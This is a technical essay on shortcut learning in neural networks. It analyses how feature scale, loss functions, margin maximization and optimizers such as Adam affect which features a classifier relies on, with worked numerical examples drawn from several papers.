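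The experiment with four centres doesn't test what happens when features differ in scale, because all the centres were at the same distance from the origin. The patch-size experiment did change a feature's scale, but it measured alignment with the kernel, not the patch's influence after training.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, assumes very small noise in its kernel analysis. Lim and colleagues consider this assumption risky because real clusters are spread out. A feature's shrinkage depends on its noise relative to its signal. The fraction πm²/(πm² + s) equals π/(π + s/m²), so moving every centre ten times farther from the origin changes it as much as dividing the noise variance by 100. Larger features therefore have less noise relative to their signal, and their shares π have less effect on the fraction.

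### The weight rises before it falls

The claim that the weight scales inversely with distance is accurate only for distant clusters. When πm² is much larger than s, the weight is close to 1/m. When πm² is much smaller than s, it is close to πm/s, which rises with m. The derivative of the weight with respect to m has the same sign as s − πm², so the weight peaks at

m = √(s/π),

where it equals ½√(π/s). At the peak, the signal and the noise contribute equally to the feature's mean square, and the eigenvalue is 2s. A small feature gets little weight because relying on it would bring in more noise than signal. As the signal grows, relying on it becomes worthwhile and the weight rises. Past the peak, the output at the centre is already more than halfway to the label, and the weight falls because a larger input needs less of it.

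A two-feature example shows how this affects comparisons. One axis has clusters at +m_x and −m_x with a total share of 0.9, and the other has clusters at +1 and −1 with a total share of 0.1. Clusters on the positive side of each axis are labelled +1 and those on the negative side −1, and every cluster has noise variance 0.25. The two centres on each axis aren't at right angles, but the general formula for the weight covers them. Their labels and positions change sign together, so the two clusters' numerators add, and the formulas for λ and w hold with π as the axis's total share.

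The table gives two versions of the contribution. The contribution at the centre is wm, which is how much the feature moves the output at the centre of its own clusters. The overall contribution is w√λ, the weight times the feature's root mean square over all the data.

| Feature | Eigenvalue | Weight | Contribution at the centre | Overall contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, m_x = 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.347 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
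| First, m_x = 1 | 1.15 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| First, m_x = 3 | 8.35 | 0.323 | 0.970 | 0.934 |
| First, m_x = 10 | 90.25 | 0.100 | 0.997 | 0.947 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.169 |

The weight of the first feature peaks at 0.949, when m_x = 0.53. At m_x = 3 it is already within about 3% of 1/m_x. At m_x = 0.1 it is 0.347, whereas 1/m_x is 10.

Eigenvalue and weight rank the two features in opposite orders at both ends of the table. At m_x = 10, the first feature has an eigenvalue 258 times as large as the second's but only about a third of its weight. At m_x = 0.1, the first feature has the smaller eigenvalue and the larger weight, as in Lim and colleagues' case of a populous cluster near the origin. The rankings agree at m_x = 1 and m_x = 3. Solving for the crossing points shows that the rankings disagree when m_x is between 0.08 and 0.33 or above 3.42. "Comparable" distances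 can therefore cover a fairly wide range here, with the first feature's centres anywhere from a third of the second's distance to more than three times it.

### The contribution and the eigenvalue

Multiplying the weight by m removes the conflict at the top of the range. The contribution at the centre is

wm = πm²/(s + πm²) = (λ − s)/λ = 1 − s/λ.

All features in the mixture have the same s, so a larger eigenvalue always means a larger contribution at the centre, but the two are far from proportional. Going from m_x = 3 to m_x = 10 multiplies the eigenvalue by almost 11 but adds less than 0.03 to the contribution, which can't exceed 1.

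When the two features push the output in opposite directions, the one with the larger eigenvalue determines its sign at both m_x = 10 and m_x = 0.1. Consider an input with the first feature at −m_x and the second at +1, a combination that is absent from the training mixture but might appear in a test set. The output is the second feature's contribution at the centre minus the first's. At m_x = 10 it is 0.286 − 0.997 = −0.711, so the first feature determines the sign even though it has the smaller weight. At m_x = 0.1 it is 0.286 − 0.035 = 0.251, so the second feature determines the sign.

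The overall contribution is less orderly. Since w = πm/λ, it equals

w√λ = √(π(1 − s/λ)).

For a given share, the overall contribution also rises with the eigenvalue as m grows. But it includes a factor for the share, because a feature of a populous cluster affects more examples. At m_x = 0.1, the first feature has the smaller eigenvalue but a slightly larger overall contribution, 0.177 against 0.169. At m_x = 0.2, its eigenvalue is 0.286, below the second's 0.35, yet it accounts for 80% of the output's mean square. So Lim and colleagues are right that the spectrum can understate a populous feature with a small signal, and in this range the problem isn't just an artefact of measuring influence by weight. But at large m_x, the overall contribution agrees with the eigenvalue, and only the weight goes in the opposite direction.

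That second conflict comes from a choice of scale in the proof of Proposition 3.2. Lim and colleagues adapted the derivation from Hermann and colleagues, but wrote the output in terms of projections v · x on unit-length directions, whereas the original used normalized eigenfunctions. A normalized eigenfunction is φ = v · x/√λ, so its coefficient is w√λ, the overall contribution. If they had kept the original scaling, the coefficient would have risen with distance, and they would not have found the limitation they reported for distant clusters.

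The weight measures how sensitive the output is to a given movement along a feature's direction. In the example, inputs in the second feature's clusters have only noise along the first axis, and the first feature's weight determines how much that noise changes their outputs. The network gets 10% of these inputs wrong at m_x = 0.1, 25% at m_x = 1, 9% at m_x = 3 and 3% at m_x = 10. This error rate rises and falls with the first feature's weight, while the second feature's weight stays at 0.286. Enlarging the first feature from 1 to 10 therefore helps on examples that lack it, because the network needs less weight on that axis and the noise there affects the output less. The same enlargement makes the network more likely to be wrong when the feature is present and misleading. For an input with the features at −m_x and +1, whose correct label follows the second feature, the error rate with noise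 included rises from 88% to almost 100%. Whether a larger shortcut causes more errors thus depends on whether the test examples lack the shortcut or contradict it.

### Changing the units

All the calculations so far involve signal scaling. To describe a unit change by a factor c, the noise variance has to differ between directions, which the derivation of M allows. If s now stands for the average noise variance along one feature's own axis, and the noise is independent across axes, the formulas for λ and w still apply to that feature. The unit change turns m into cm and s into c²s, so

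λ becomes c²s + πc²m² = c²λ, and w becomes πcm/(c²λ) = w/c.

The contribution at the centre is still (w/c)(cm) = wm. The identity 1 − s/λ also holds, but the contribution no longer rises with the eigenvalue, because s and λ are both multiplied by c² and their ratio stays the same.

The whole function stays the same, as it did when length changed from centimetres to metres. A unit change doesn't alter the set of functions that a linear network can represent, so the function with the lowest mean squared error stays the same and only its coefficients change. This argument doesn't require a Gaussian mixture or uncorrelated features. StatLect's *Ridge regression* gives the textbook version for ordinary least squares, where doubling a regressor halves its coefficient.

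Looking only at eigenvalues and weights, it is easy to confuse a unit change with signal scaling. Start with the first feature at m_x = 1 and apply each kind of enlargement with a factor of ten:

| First feature | Original | Signal × 10 | Units × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the centres | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance on its axis | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Eigenvalue | 1.15 | 90.25 | 115 |
| Weight | 0.783 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
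| Contribution at the centre | 0.783 | 0.997 | 0.783 |
| Errors in the feature's own clusters | 3% | almost none | 3% |
| Errors in the other clusters | 25% | 3% | 25% |

Both changes increase the eigenvalue about a hundredfold and cut the weight to about a tenth. Signal scaling produces a better classifier for these clusters, while the unit change leaves the classifier the same. Because the weight drops in both cases, we need the overall contribution to distinguish them. It rises from 0.839 to 0.947 under signal scaling and stays at 0.839 under a unit change.

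This distinction also matters when comparing theories of shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* makes a feature more available by multiplying its mean and its noise by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing its units. The paper proves that linear networks show no bias towards the more available feature. This is compatible with the results of Lim and colleagues because their distance m changes the signal without changing the noise.

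The invariance fails if training adds an explicit ridge penalty, which is why StatLect recommends standardizing the variables first. With a ridge of 1 per example, the contribution of the first feature at m_x = 1 drops from 0.783 to 0.9/(1.15 + 1) = 0.42. Multiplying the feature's values by ten brings the contribution back to 90/(115 + 1) = 0.78, and dividing the original values by ten reduces it to less than 0.01. The noise in the inputs also acts as a penalty, but changing the units rescales it along with the signal, while the explicit ridge stays the same size.

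## Does feature scale matter more with cross-entropy loss or redundant features?

Feature scale matters most when the training data don't determine a single best classifier, which can happen with either redundant features or cross-entropy loss. In the last section's linear networks, changing a feature's units changed its eigenvalue and weight but not the converged function, because only one function minimized the squared error. When two features carry the same information, many functions fit equally well, and gradient descent converges to one that relies mostly on the larger feature. Cross-entropy can have a similar effect when a classifier can separate the data perfectly, even if squared error would have a unique solution.

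### Redundant features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is x = y(B, 1). Both features predict the label perfectly and differ only in scale. A linear network f(x) = w · x fits every label exactly when Bw₁ + w₂ = 1. At B = 3, for example, it can fit the labels using only the first feature, with weights (1/3, 0), or only the second, with weights (0, 1).

Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, chooses between these solutions. Every gradient is a multiple of (B, 1), so the weights move along that direction until they fit the labels, at

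w = (B, 1)/(B² + 1).

This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. At B = 3, the larger feature has a weight of 0.3 and contributes 0.9 to the output, while the smaller feature has a weight of 0.1 and contributes 0.1. The larger feature contributes more because it could produce an output of 1 on its own with a weight of only 1/3, whereas the smaller feature would need a weight of 1.

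So the larger feature has both the larger weight and the larger contribution, unlike the distant clusters of the last section. The ratio of the weights is B and the ratio of the contributions is B². (Both weights shrink as B grows beyond 1, so the comparison has to be between the features. At B = 10 they are 0.099 and 0.0099.)

The contributions are proportional to the features' mean squares, B² and 1, so a feature's scale does measure its influence here. The spectrum still doesn't show how the output divides between the features, because the kernel has a single positive eigenvalue, B² + 1, and its eigenfunction mixes the two.

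The features' units now matter as well. If the two features have equal scale, each contributes half. Multiplying the first feature's values by ten raises its contribution to 0.99, and it will determine the network's prediction on almost any input where the two features point to different answers.

Exact redundancy is rare, but near-redundancy has a similar effect if training is short. If B is still 3 and each feature has independent noise with a tenth of its signal's standard deviation, the squared-error solution becomes unique, and each feature contributes about 0.50 whatever the units. But the eigenvalues are 10.08 and 0.018, so the network first learns the combination with the larger one. This gives contributions close to 0.9 and 0.1, and evening them out takes about 560 times as long. A ridge penalty or too little data can also stop the network from evening them out.

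### Maximum margins under cross-entropy

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y f(x) is the margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the classes overlap, increasing the weights eventually raises the loss on misclassified examples by more than it lowers the loss on the others, so the total loss has a minimum at finite weights. In that case, as with squared error, changing a feature's units doesn't change the function that minimizes the loss, if no feature is redundant.

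If a linear classifier can get every training example right, however, its weights grow without limit, and the decision boundary depends only on their direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which maximizes the smallest margin relative to the norm of its weights. Equivalently, it has the smallest norm among classifiers whose margins are all at least 1.

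Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example with a large margin m is scaled by about exp(−m). Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins therefore supply almost the whole gradient, and the weight vector ends up as a combination of those examples. For x = y(B, 1), all margins are equal, so the weight vector points along (B, 1) from the first step. The outputs grow without bound, but at B = 3 the larger feature always contributes 90% of each output.

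Convergence is usually much slower than in this example. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the shortfall in the margin shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the shortfall after a million steps is still half of what it was after 1,000. A network can therefore reach a tiny training loss well before it reaches the maximum-margin direction.

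### Adam and the choice of norm

The preference for larger features depends on which norm of the weights the optimizer favours keeping small. For gradient descent, it is the Euclidean norm. Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. For x = y(B, 1), the gradient for w₁ is always B times the gradient for w₂, so after this division both weights grow at the same rate. Equal growth maximizes the margin relative to the size of the largest weight (the max norm).

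When the weights are scaled so that the output is 1 at B = 3, each weight is 0.25 and the contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. In general, the ratio of the contributions is B instead of B².

| Size of the first feature (B) | Contributions, Euclidean norm | Contributions, max norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
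| 10 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training makes the contributions equal under either norm.

With Adam, a feature's influence also depends on whether it is larger because it covers more pixels or because its pixels are brighter. If one feature is a patch of nine pixels and the other is a single pixel of the same brightness, both norms give all ten pixels the same weight, so the patch contributes 0.9. Replacing the patch with one pixel three times as bright keeps the mean square the same. That pixel also contributes 0.9 under the Euclidean norm, but only 0.75 under the max norm. Two features can therefore have the same scale in the kernel x · x′ and still differ in influence after training with Adam.

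*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) proved that Adam converges to the largest max-norm margin in linear logistic regression. The analysis omits ε, the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is fixed and positive, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so the division stops equalizing their sizes and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Earlier work showed that Adam then converges to the largest Euclidean margin.

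Fan and Szepesvári calculated how long this takes. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². The classifier changes much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already large by then and small updates barely change their direction. In experiments on simulated data with ε as low as 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after the updates had come to strongly resemble gradient descent. In the two-feature example at B = 3, the larger feature's contribution would therefore stay near 0.75 for a very long time before drifting towards 0.9. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default.

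These results are for training on the whole dataset at every step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step and constructed datasets on which it converges to the Euclidean maximum margin instead. On general data, they found that it favours a norm that depends on the data. The two-feature example can't show this difference, because yx is the same for every example. How strongly a classifier trained with Adam favours large features can therefore depend on the batch size and the data.

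There is some evidence that Adam also spreads influence across features in nonlinear networks. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on three Gaussian clusters, where the best classifier uses both input coordinates. With gradient descent, all the hidden neurons lined up with one coordinate, while with Adam they spread over three directions and the network used both coordinates. They proved that this also happens with a simplified version of Adam without momentum, because both coordinates of each update have the same size even when the gradient along one is much weaker. Adam was also more accurate than stochastic gradient descent on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets with known shortcuts.

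### A large shortcut beside a perfect core feature

Redundancy in the last two examples was complete, since both features always matched the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked what happens when only the core feature is perfect. Their inputs have the form

x = [Bz, y, noise],

where z is a shortcut that equals the label 90% of the time and the noise consists of independent standard Gaussian values. They set B = 10, used 300 input dimensions and trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

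The second coordinate is the label, so a classifier could use it alone and make no mistakes. The trained model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut agreed with the label and only about 30% when it disagreed.

Puli and colleagues explain this through the norm of the weights. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to reach margins of 1, so its squared norm is 1. A classifier that uses only the shortcut needs a squared norm of just 1/B², or 0.01. It misclassifies the k training examples where the shortcut is wrong, but the model can memorize these from their noise. To do so, it can set the noise weights to a multiple of the sum of yᵢuᵢ over the k examples, where uᵢ is the noise in example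 i. Each of these examples then gains a margin proportional to the dimension d, while the effect on every other example averages zero and has a typical size that grows only as √d.

If the noise vectors were exactly at right angles, fitting the k examples would cost 4k/d. The whole classifier would have a squared norm of

1/B² + 4k/d.

With k = 10, d = 300 and B = 10, the total is 0.143, far below the core feature's 1. Scale acts much like a threshold here. At B = 1 the total is 1.13, so the shortcut has no advantage over the core feature, while raising B from 10 to 100 lowers the total by only 0.01.

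Their Theorem 1 makes the argument precise. For constants C₁, C₂ and N₀, suppose that the number of training examples n exceeds N₀, that k is less than n/10, that d is at least C₁k log(3n), and that B exceeds C₂√(d/k). Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

B w_z > w_y,

where w_z is the weight on the shortcut and w_y the weight on the core feature. The theorem compares contributions, because the shortcut's size is B and the core feature's is 1. It does not say that the shortcut has the larger weight. In the example with k = 10, the cheapest mixture of the two strategies gives the shortcut a contribution of about 0.87 and the core feature 0.13, if we again ignore the effect of the noise weights on other examples. Their weights are 0.087 and 0.125. Ranking these features by weight would put the core feature first, although the shortcut moves the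 output seven times as far.

The theorem is harder to apply to the experiment. With about 100 examples on which the shortcut is wrong, k log(3n) is roughly 800, so 300 dimensions are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The simple estimate also rises to 1.34, above the value for using the core feature. Slow convergence may therefore explain part of the result. The first gradient descent step from zero changes the two weights in a ratio of 8 to 1 and their contributions in a ratio of 80 to 1, and the shortcut could keep much of this lead for a long time. In a version with 200 dimensions, the shortcut still had some weight, but the model reached 100% test accuracy.

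Weight decay doesn't solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, Puli and colleagues found that a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties made it worse than no penalty. Weight decay penalizes the core feature more than the shortcut, for the same reason that an explicit ridge favoured larger features under squared error.

### Uniform margins

The maximum-margin rule only requires every margin to be at least 1, so a classifier can have larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. A classifier that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for this data when there are more examples than dimensions (Theorem 2). In that case, a linear classifier with the same margin b on every training example must have a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else. Because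 the shortcut is right on some examples and wrong on others, any weight on it makes the margins unequal, and the noise has too few dimensions to correct this on every example.

With squared error instead of cross-entropy, a linear model trained to convergence on the same 1,000 examples would use only the core feature, whatever the value of B, because the loss is zero exactly when all margins equal 1. The eigenvalues would still affect how long this takes. They are about 100.6 and 0.36 for the two informative features, so the model would learn the shortcut first and take roughly 280 times as long to stop relying on it.

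The classifier with uniform margins is unique only when there are more examples than dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have uniform margins, and the one with the smallest norm can again favour a large shortcut, so squared error has the redundancy problem too.

Puli and colleagues designed margin control, a set of losses that push margins towards a common value. Each loss falls as a margin grows to some point, then rises beyond it. One adds a multiple of f(x)² to the cross-entropy. On the linear task, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. A two-layer network on similar data also reached 100% with margin control, compared with less than 50% with ordinary cross-entropy.

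The gains on real datasets were smaller. With the f(x)² penalty, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. These figures are averages of only two runs, and accuracy with ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 9 points.

### Gradient starvation

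The f(x)² penalty came from an earlier theory that ties the kernel's eigenvalues directly to a feature's influence after training. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) argued that under cross-entropy, a feature the network learns quickly can prevent it from learning others. Once the network uses the fast feature to classify an example correctly, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network can learn little from it about slower features.

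They analyzed a lazy network using a matrix with one row per training example. Each row is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, multiplied by the example's label. The matrix has singular value decomposition USVᵀ. They call each column of V a "feature", and the matching singular value in S is its strength. The squared strengths are the eigenvalues of the N × N kernel matrix, written Nλᵢ so far, because multiplying rows by ±1 doesn't change the eigenvalues. These features are therefore eigenvector patterns, which can mix several properties of the input. The network's response to a feature is the sum of the training margins weighted by the matching column of U.

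With a penalty of δ/2 times the sum of squared parameters, it is easier to follow one number per example than to follow the parameters. Let αᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)), which measures how strongly example i still pulls on the parameters. It is 1/2 at a margin of zero and close to 0 for an example that the network classifies confidently. The solution satisfies

log((1 − α)/α) = (1/δ) U S² Uᵀ α,

with the logarithm and division taken entry by entry. The left side is the vector of margins. The matrix on the right links the examples to each other, so a change in one singular value can affect the response to every feature.

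Theorem 2 of Pezeshki and colleagues shows that when two features are slightly mixed across examples, so that U is close to the identity matrix, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. They illustrated this with two training points, a larger amount of mixing (0.6) and a strength of 2 for the second feature. In the solution at δ = 0.1, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6, which increases its eigenvalue ninefold, raises the response to it from 3.71 to 6.23 and lowers the response to the second from 0.53 to 0.36. The response to the second feature falls by about a third even though its eigenvalue hasn't changed.

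Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the outputs instead of the parameters. It replaces the parameter penalty with γ/2 times the sum of f(xᵢ)². In the algebra, this puts a factor of S⁻² next to S², the two cancel, and the solution satisfies

log((1 − α)/α) = α/γ.

Each training example now has its own equation, with no singular values in it. These equations are identical, so spectral decoupling gives every training example the same margin (1.63 at γ = 0.1) whenever the network can fit any set of training outputs.

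The eigenvalues still affect predictions on new inputs. If all training margins equal 1.63, a lazy network started from zero has learned exactly 1.63 times the function it would have learned with squared error. As with squared error, it learns patterns with large eigenvalues more completely when data are limited. Spectral decoupling removes the competition between features that cross-entropy adds, but not the kernel's bias toward larger features.

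An experiment on Colored-MNIST suggests that spectral decoupling reduces a shortcut's influence without removing it. Pezeshki and colleagues reversed the usual link between colour and label in the test set. Ordinary training got 23.7% of the test images right and spectral decoupling got 68.4%, where label noise limits any method to 75%. When they removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks got 9.4% right. Both had therefore learned the colour, but the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh the colour when the digit was present. They tuned the penalty on the test data, so the 68.4% is biased upward.

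Puli and colleagues accept that spectral decoupling works but dispute that gradient starvation explains why. The proof of gradient starvation assumes that training examples are almost orthogonal. In their linear task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of around 101, so the assumption fails badly. Spectral decoupling still works on this task because it encourages uniform margins.

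### Is margin maximization the cause?

Lim and colleagues accept that maximizing margins can produce shortcut learning but deny that it is the only major cause. Their Corollary 3.3 considers cross-entropy plus the output penalty γf(x)²/2 in a linear network with unlimited data. With the output again split into terms wⱼfⱼ(x), where fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · x, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

wⱼ = (average of y fⱼ(x)/(1 + exp(y f(x)))) / (γ × average of fⱼ(x)²).

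As γ grows, the outputs shrink towards zero and 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) approaches 1/2 for every example. Each weight then approaches the squared-error weight divided by 2γ. Dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't move the decision boundary, so a strong output penalty gives nearly the same boundary as squared error.

That boundary can still favour the shortcut. In the earlier example with four clusters at equal distances, where the shortcut clusters held 90% of the data, a strong output penalty shrinks both weights but leaves the shortcut with 2.7 times the weight of the core feature. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty divides every weight by 1 + γ, so the boundary stays the same however strong the penalty is.

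Lim and colleagues checked this in another four-cluster experiment, using each loss with penalties of 0.1 and 1.0. The penalty moved only the cross-entropy boundary, which matched the squared-error boundary at a penalty of 1.0.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem, because they make different assumptions about the core feature. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature is perfect and noise-free, so the best function under squared error ignores the shortcut. The clusters of Lim and colleagues are noisy in every direction, so the shortcut adds information the core feature lacks, and even the best function uses it.

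Adding noise of variance v to the core feature in the first dataset connects the two cases. With unlimited data, the shortcut contributes 0.8v/(0.36 + v) to the squared-error solution. The core feature contributes 0.36/(0.36 + v), counting only the part that carries the label.

| Noise variance of the core feature | Accuracy using the core feature alone | Shortcut's contribution | Core feature's contribution |
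|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.26 |

At zero noise, only something like margin maximization or limited training can make the network rely on the shortcut. Above a noise variance of 0.45, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature even when margins are treated uniformly, which is the case Lim and colleagues consider. The shortcut's size B appears in neither formula, so the shortcut's influence here comes only from how informative it is, whereas under margin maximization it also comes from how large its values are. Margin control can therefore reduce the advantage of a large shortcut, but it can't remove a preference that the training labels support.

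Real data probably involve both. Puli and colleagues found wrong hair-colour labels in CelebA, so even a feature that captured hair colour exactly would not predict the labels perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 72.8% with ordinary training and 79.4% with one of their margin-control losses. Accuracy reached 89% when they used the same loss on a subset with equal group sizes, which removes the link between gender and hair colour. The subset was much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that controlling margins removed only part of the gender shortcut's influence.

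## Do nonlinear networks rely more on larger features?

In controlled experiments, nonlinear networks rely more on larger features, even when a smaller feature predicts the label better. But a nonlinear network can undo a change in a feature's scale as easily as a linear one, so the best classifier it could learn doesn't depend on scale. The preference must therefore arise because training doesn't reach that classifier. Most of the direct evidence is in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, whose experiments are more convincing than its kernel-based explanation of them.

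### Separating scale from predictivity

Hermann and colleagues built their datasets from two latent variables, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, both are Gaussian with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

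The network doesn't see the latent variables directly. Its input is

x = α_s z_s u_s + α_c z_c u_c,

where u_s and u_c are random directions of unit length. The factor α is the feature's amplification, one of two properties that they expected to make a feature more available. The other is nesting, which passes a feature through a random network of one or more tanh layers before adding it to the input, so that the classifier has to undo more layers to recover it.

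Amplification multiplies the whole latent variable, including its noise, so it only changes the variable's units. Raising α_s to 64 times α_c multiplies the shortcut's mean square by 4,096 but does not change its predictivity.

### The reliance score

In the main experiments, the input had 100 dimensions, the core feature's predictivity was 0.9, and the correlation between the latent variables within a class was 0.6. Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples, then recorded its decisions on 900 probes in a 30 × 30 grid, with each feature ranging from −3μ to 3μ. The two features are uncorrelated on this grid, so the probes include many combinations that are rare in training.

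The score compares how closely the decisions ŷ follow each feature's sign:

reliance = (2/n) (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|),

where n is the number of probes. With decisions coded as 0 and 1, it is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of an optimal linear classifier, which for this data is the best classifier of any kind.

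For a linear classifier, the reliance score depends only on the features' contributions. Let r be the shortcut's contribution divided by the core feature's, both measured at the class means. The score is r − 1 if r is below 1, and 1 − 1/r if r is above 1. Like the contribution and the interventional effect, the score doesn't fall when a feature is larger and its weight is proportionally smaller.

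The optimal classifier gives the shortcut a weight proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c and the core feature a weight proportional to μ_c − 0.6μ_s. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, r is 0.33 and the optimal reliance is −0.67. At a predictivity of about 0.78, the shortcut's optimal weight is zero because the shortcut adds no information beyond the core feature.

A positive bias thus means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the statistics justify, but not necessarily more than on the core feature. In the paper's illustrated example, the network had a bias of 0.53. If a linear classifier had this bias with equally predictive features, the shortcut would contribute about 2.1 times as much as the core feature. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the same bias would mean a reliance of −0.14, and the core feature would still contribute slightly more than the shortcut.

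### What the experiments found

The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained with squared error for 100 epochs. When the features were equally predictive, it relied more on the larger one. Hermann and colleagues also report that, with enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern was similar when they changed the latent correlation to 0.4 or 0.8.

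Deeper networks were more biased. The depth experiment varied the number and width of the layers while keeping the data the same, with an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85. A second experiment compared activation functions in a network with two layers of 128 units, using equally predictive features and a ratio of 32. ReLU and tanh units both produced a larger bias than linear units. One hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks were "relatively unbiased".

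Nesting had a similar effect. With both features at an amplification of 0.1, networks favoured a shortcut that passed through a single tanh function over a core feature that passed through further random layers. Scale is therefore only one of the things that make a feature easy to use.

All these networks were trained with squared error, so the maximum-margin bias of cross-entropy can't explain the results. Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks on Colored-MNIST and Patched-MNIST. Those networks learned shortcuts under squared error and under spectral decoupling, as well as under cross-entropy. But their predictions matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels only early in training, and they later learned part of the core feature.

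### Why the preference must come from training

A ReLU unit computes max(0, w · x), so if a feature's values become 64 times larger, dividing the first-layer weights along its direction by 64 keeps the network's outputs the same. This also holds for tanh units and deeper networks. As in linear networks, rescaling a feature therefore doesn't change the lowest squared error the network could reach on unlimited data.

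Changing a feature's units does affect the route gradient descent takes. The network may run out of training time, have too little data to learn patterns with small eigenvalues, or settle on a suboptimal solution. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Training time can affect how much even a linear model relies on the larger feature. With an amplification ratio of 32, equal predictivities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, the two eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix differ by a factor of about 3,700. The experiments used batches of 64, so 100 epochs amount to 5,000 steps. After that many steps at the largest stable learning rate, a model with no hidden layers would have about 7% of the slower component left to learn. At a tenth of that rate, 76% would remain, and the model would rely almost entirely on the larger feature. The linear networks showed little bias,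 which suggests that they trained for nearly long enough, so the extra bias of the nonlinear networks needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that nonlinear patterns in the larger feature compete with the smaller feature. In the approximation of Karkada and colleagues, a polynomial pattern's eigenvalue is a product of feature variances multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the pattern's degree. Suppose the shortcut has variance 1, the core feature has variance 1/1,024, and the coefficient starts at 1 and falls tenfold with each degree. The core feature's linear pattern then has an eigenvalue of 0.00098. The shortcut's quadratic, cubic and quartic patterns have eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so a nonlinear network would learn all three faster than it learns to use the core feature.

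A linear network has only two patterns to learn here, and 3,200 examples are more than enough for both. A nonlinear network has to learn many more patterns from the same examples, and some of the patterns it learns first help it fit the noise in the labels. This explanation is tentative because these inputs vary in only two dimensions, where the approximation is less reliable for ReLU kernels.

### Pixel area in images

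To test the effect of scale in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature, and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They varied the circle's area from one to five times a base of 400 pixels and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

The network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area when the two features were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even when the circle was less predictive. An earlier study (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) also found that image classifiers favour the object that covers more pixels.

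Enlarging the circle is close to a unit change, since every pixel in it has the same colour and therefore the same noise. Quadrupling the circle's area affects the dot product of two images only as much as doubling its amplitude. The ResNet thus responded to a far smaller difference in scale than the ratios of 32 and 64 in the vector experiments. But the comparison is loose, because the objects moved from image to image and small objects may be harder for a convolutional network to locate.

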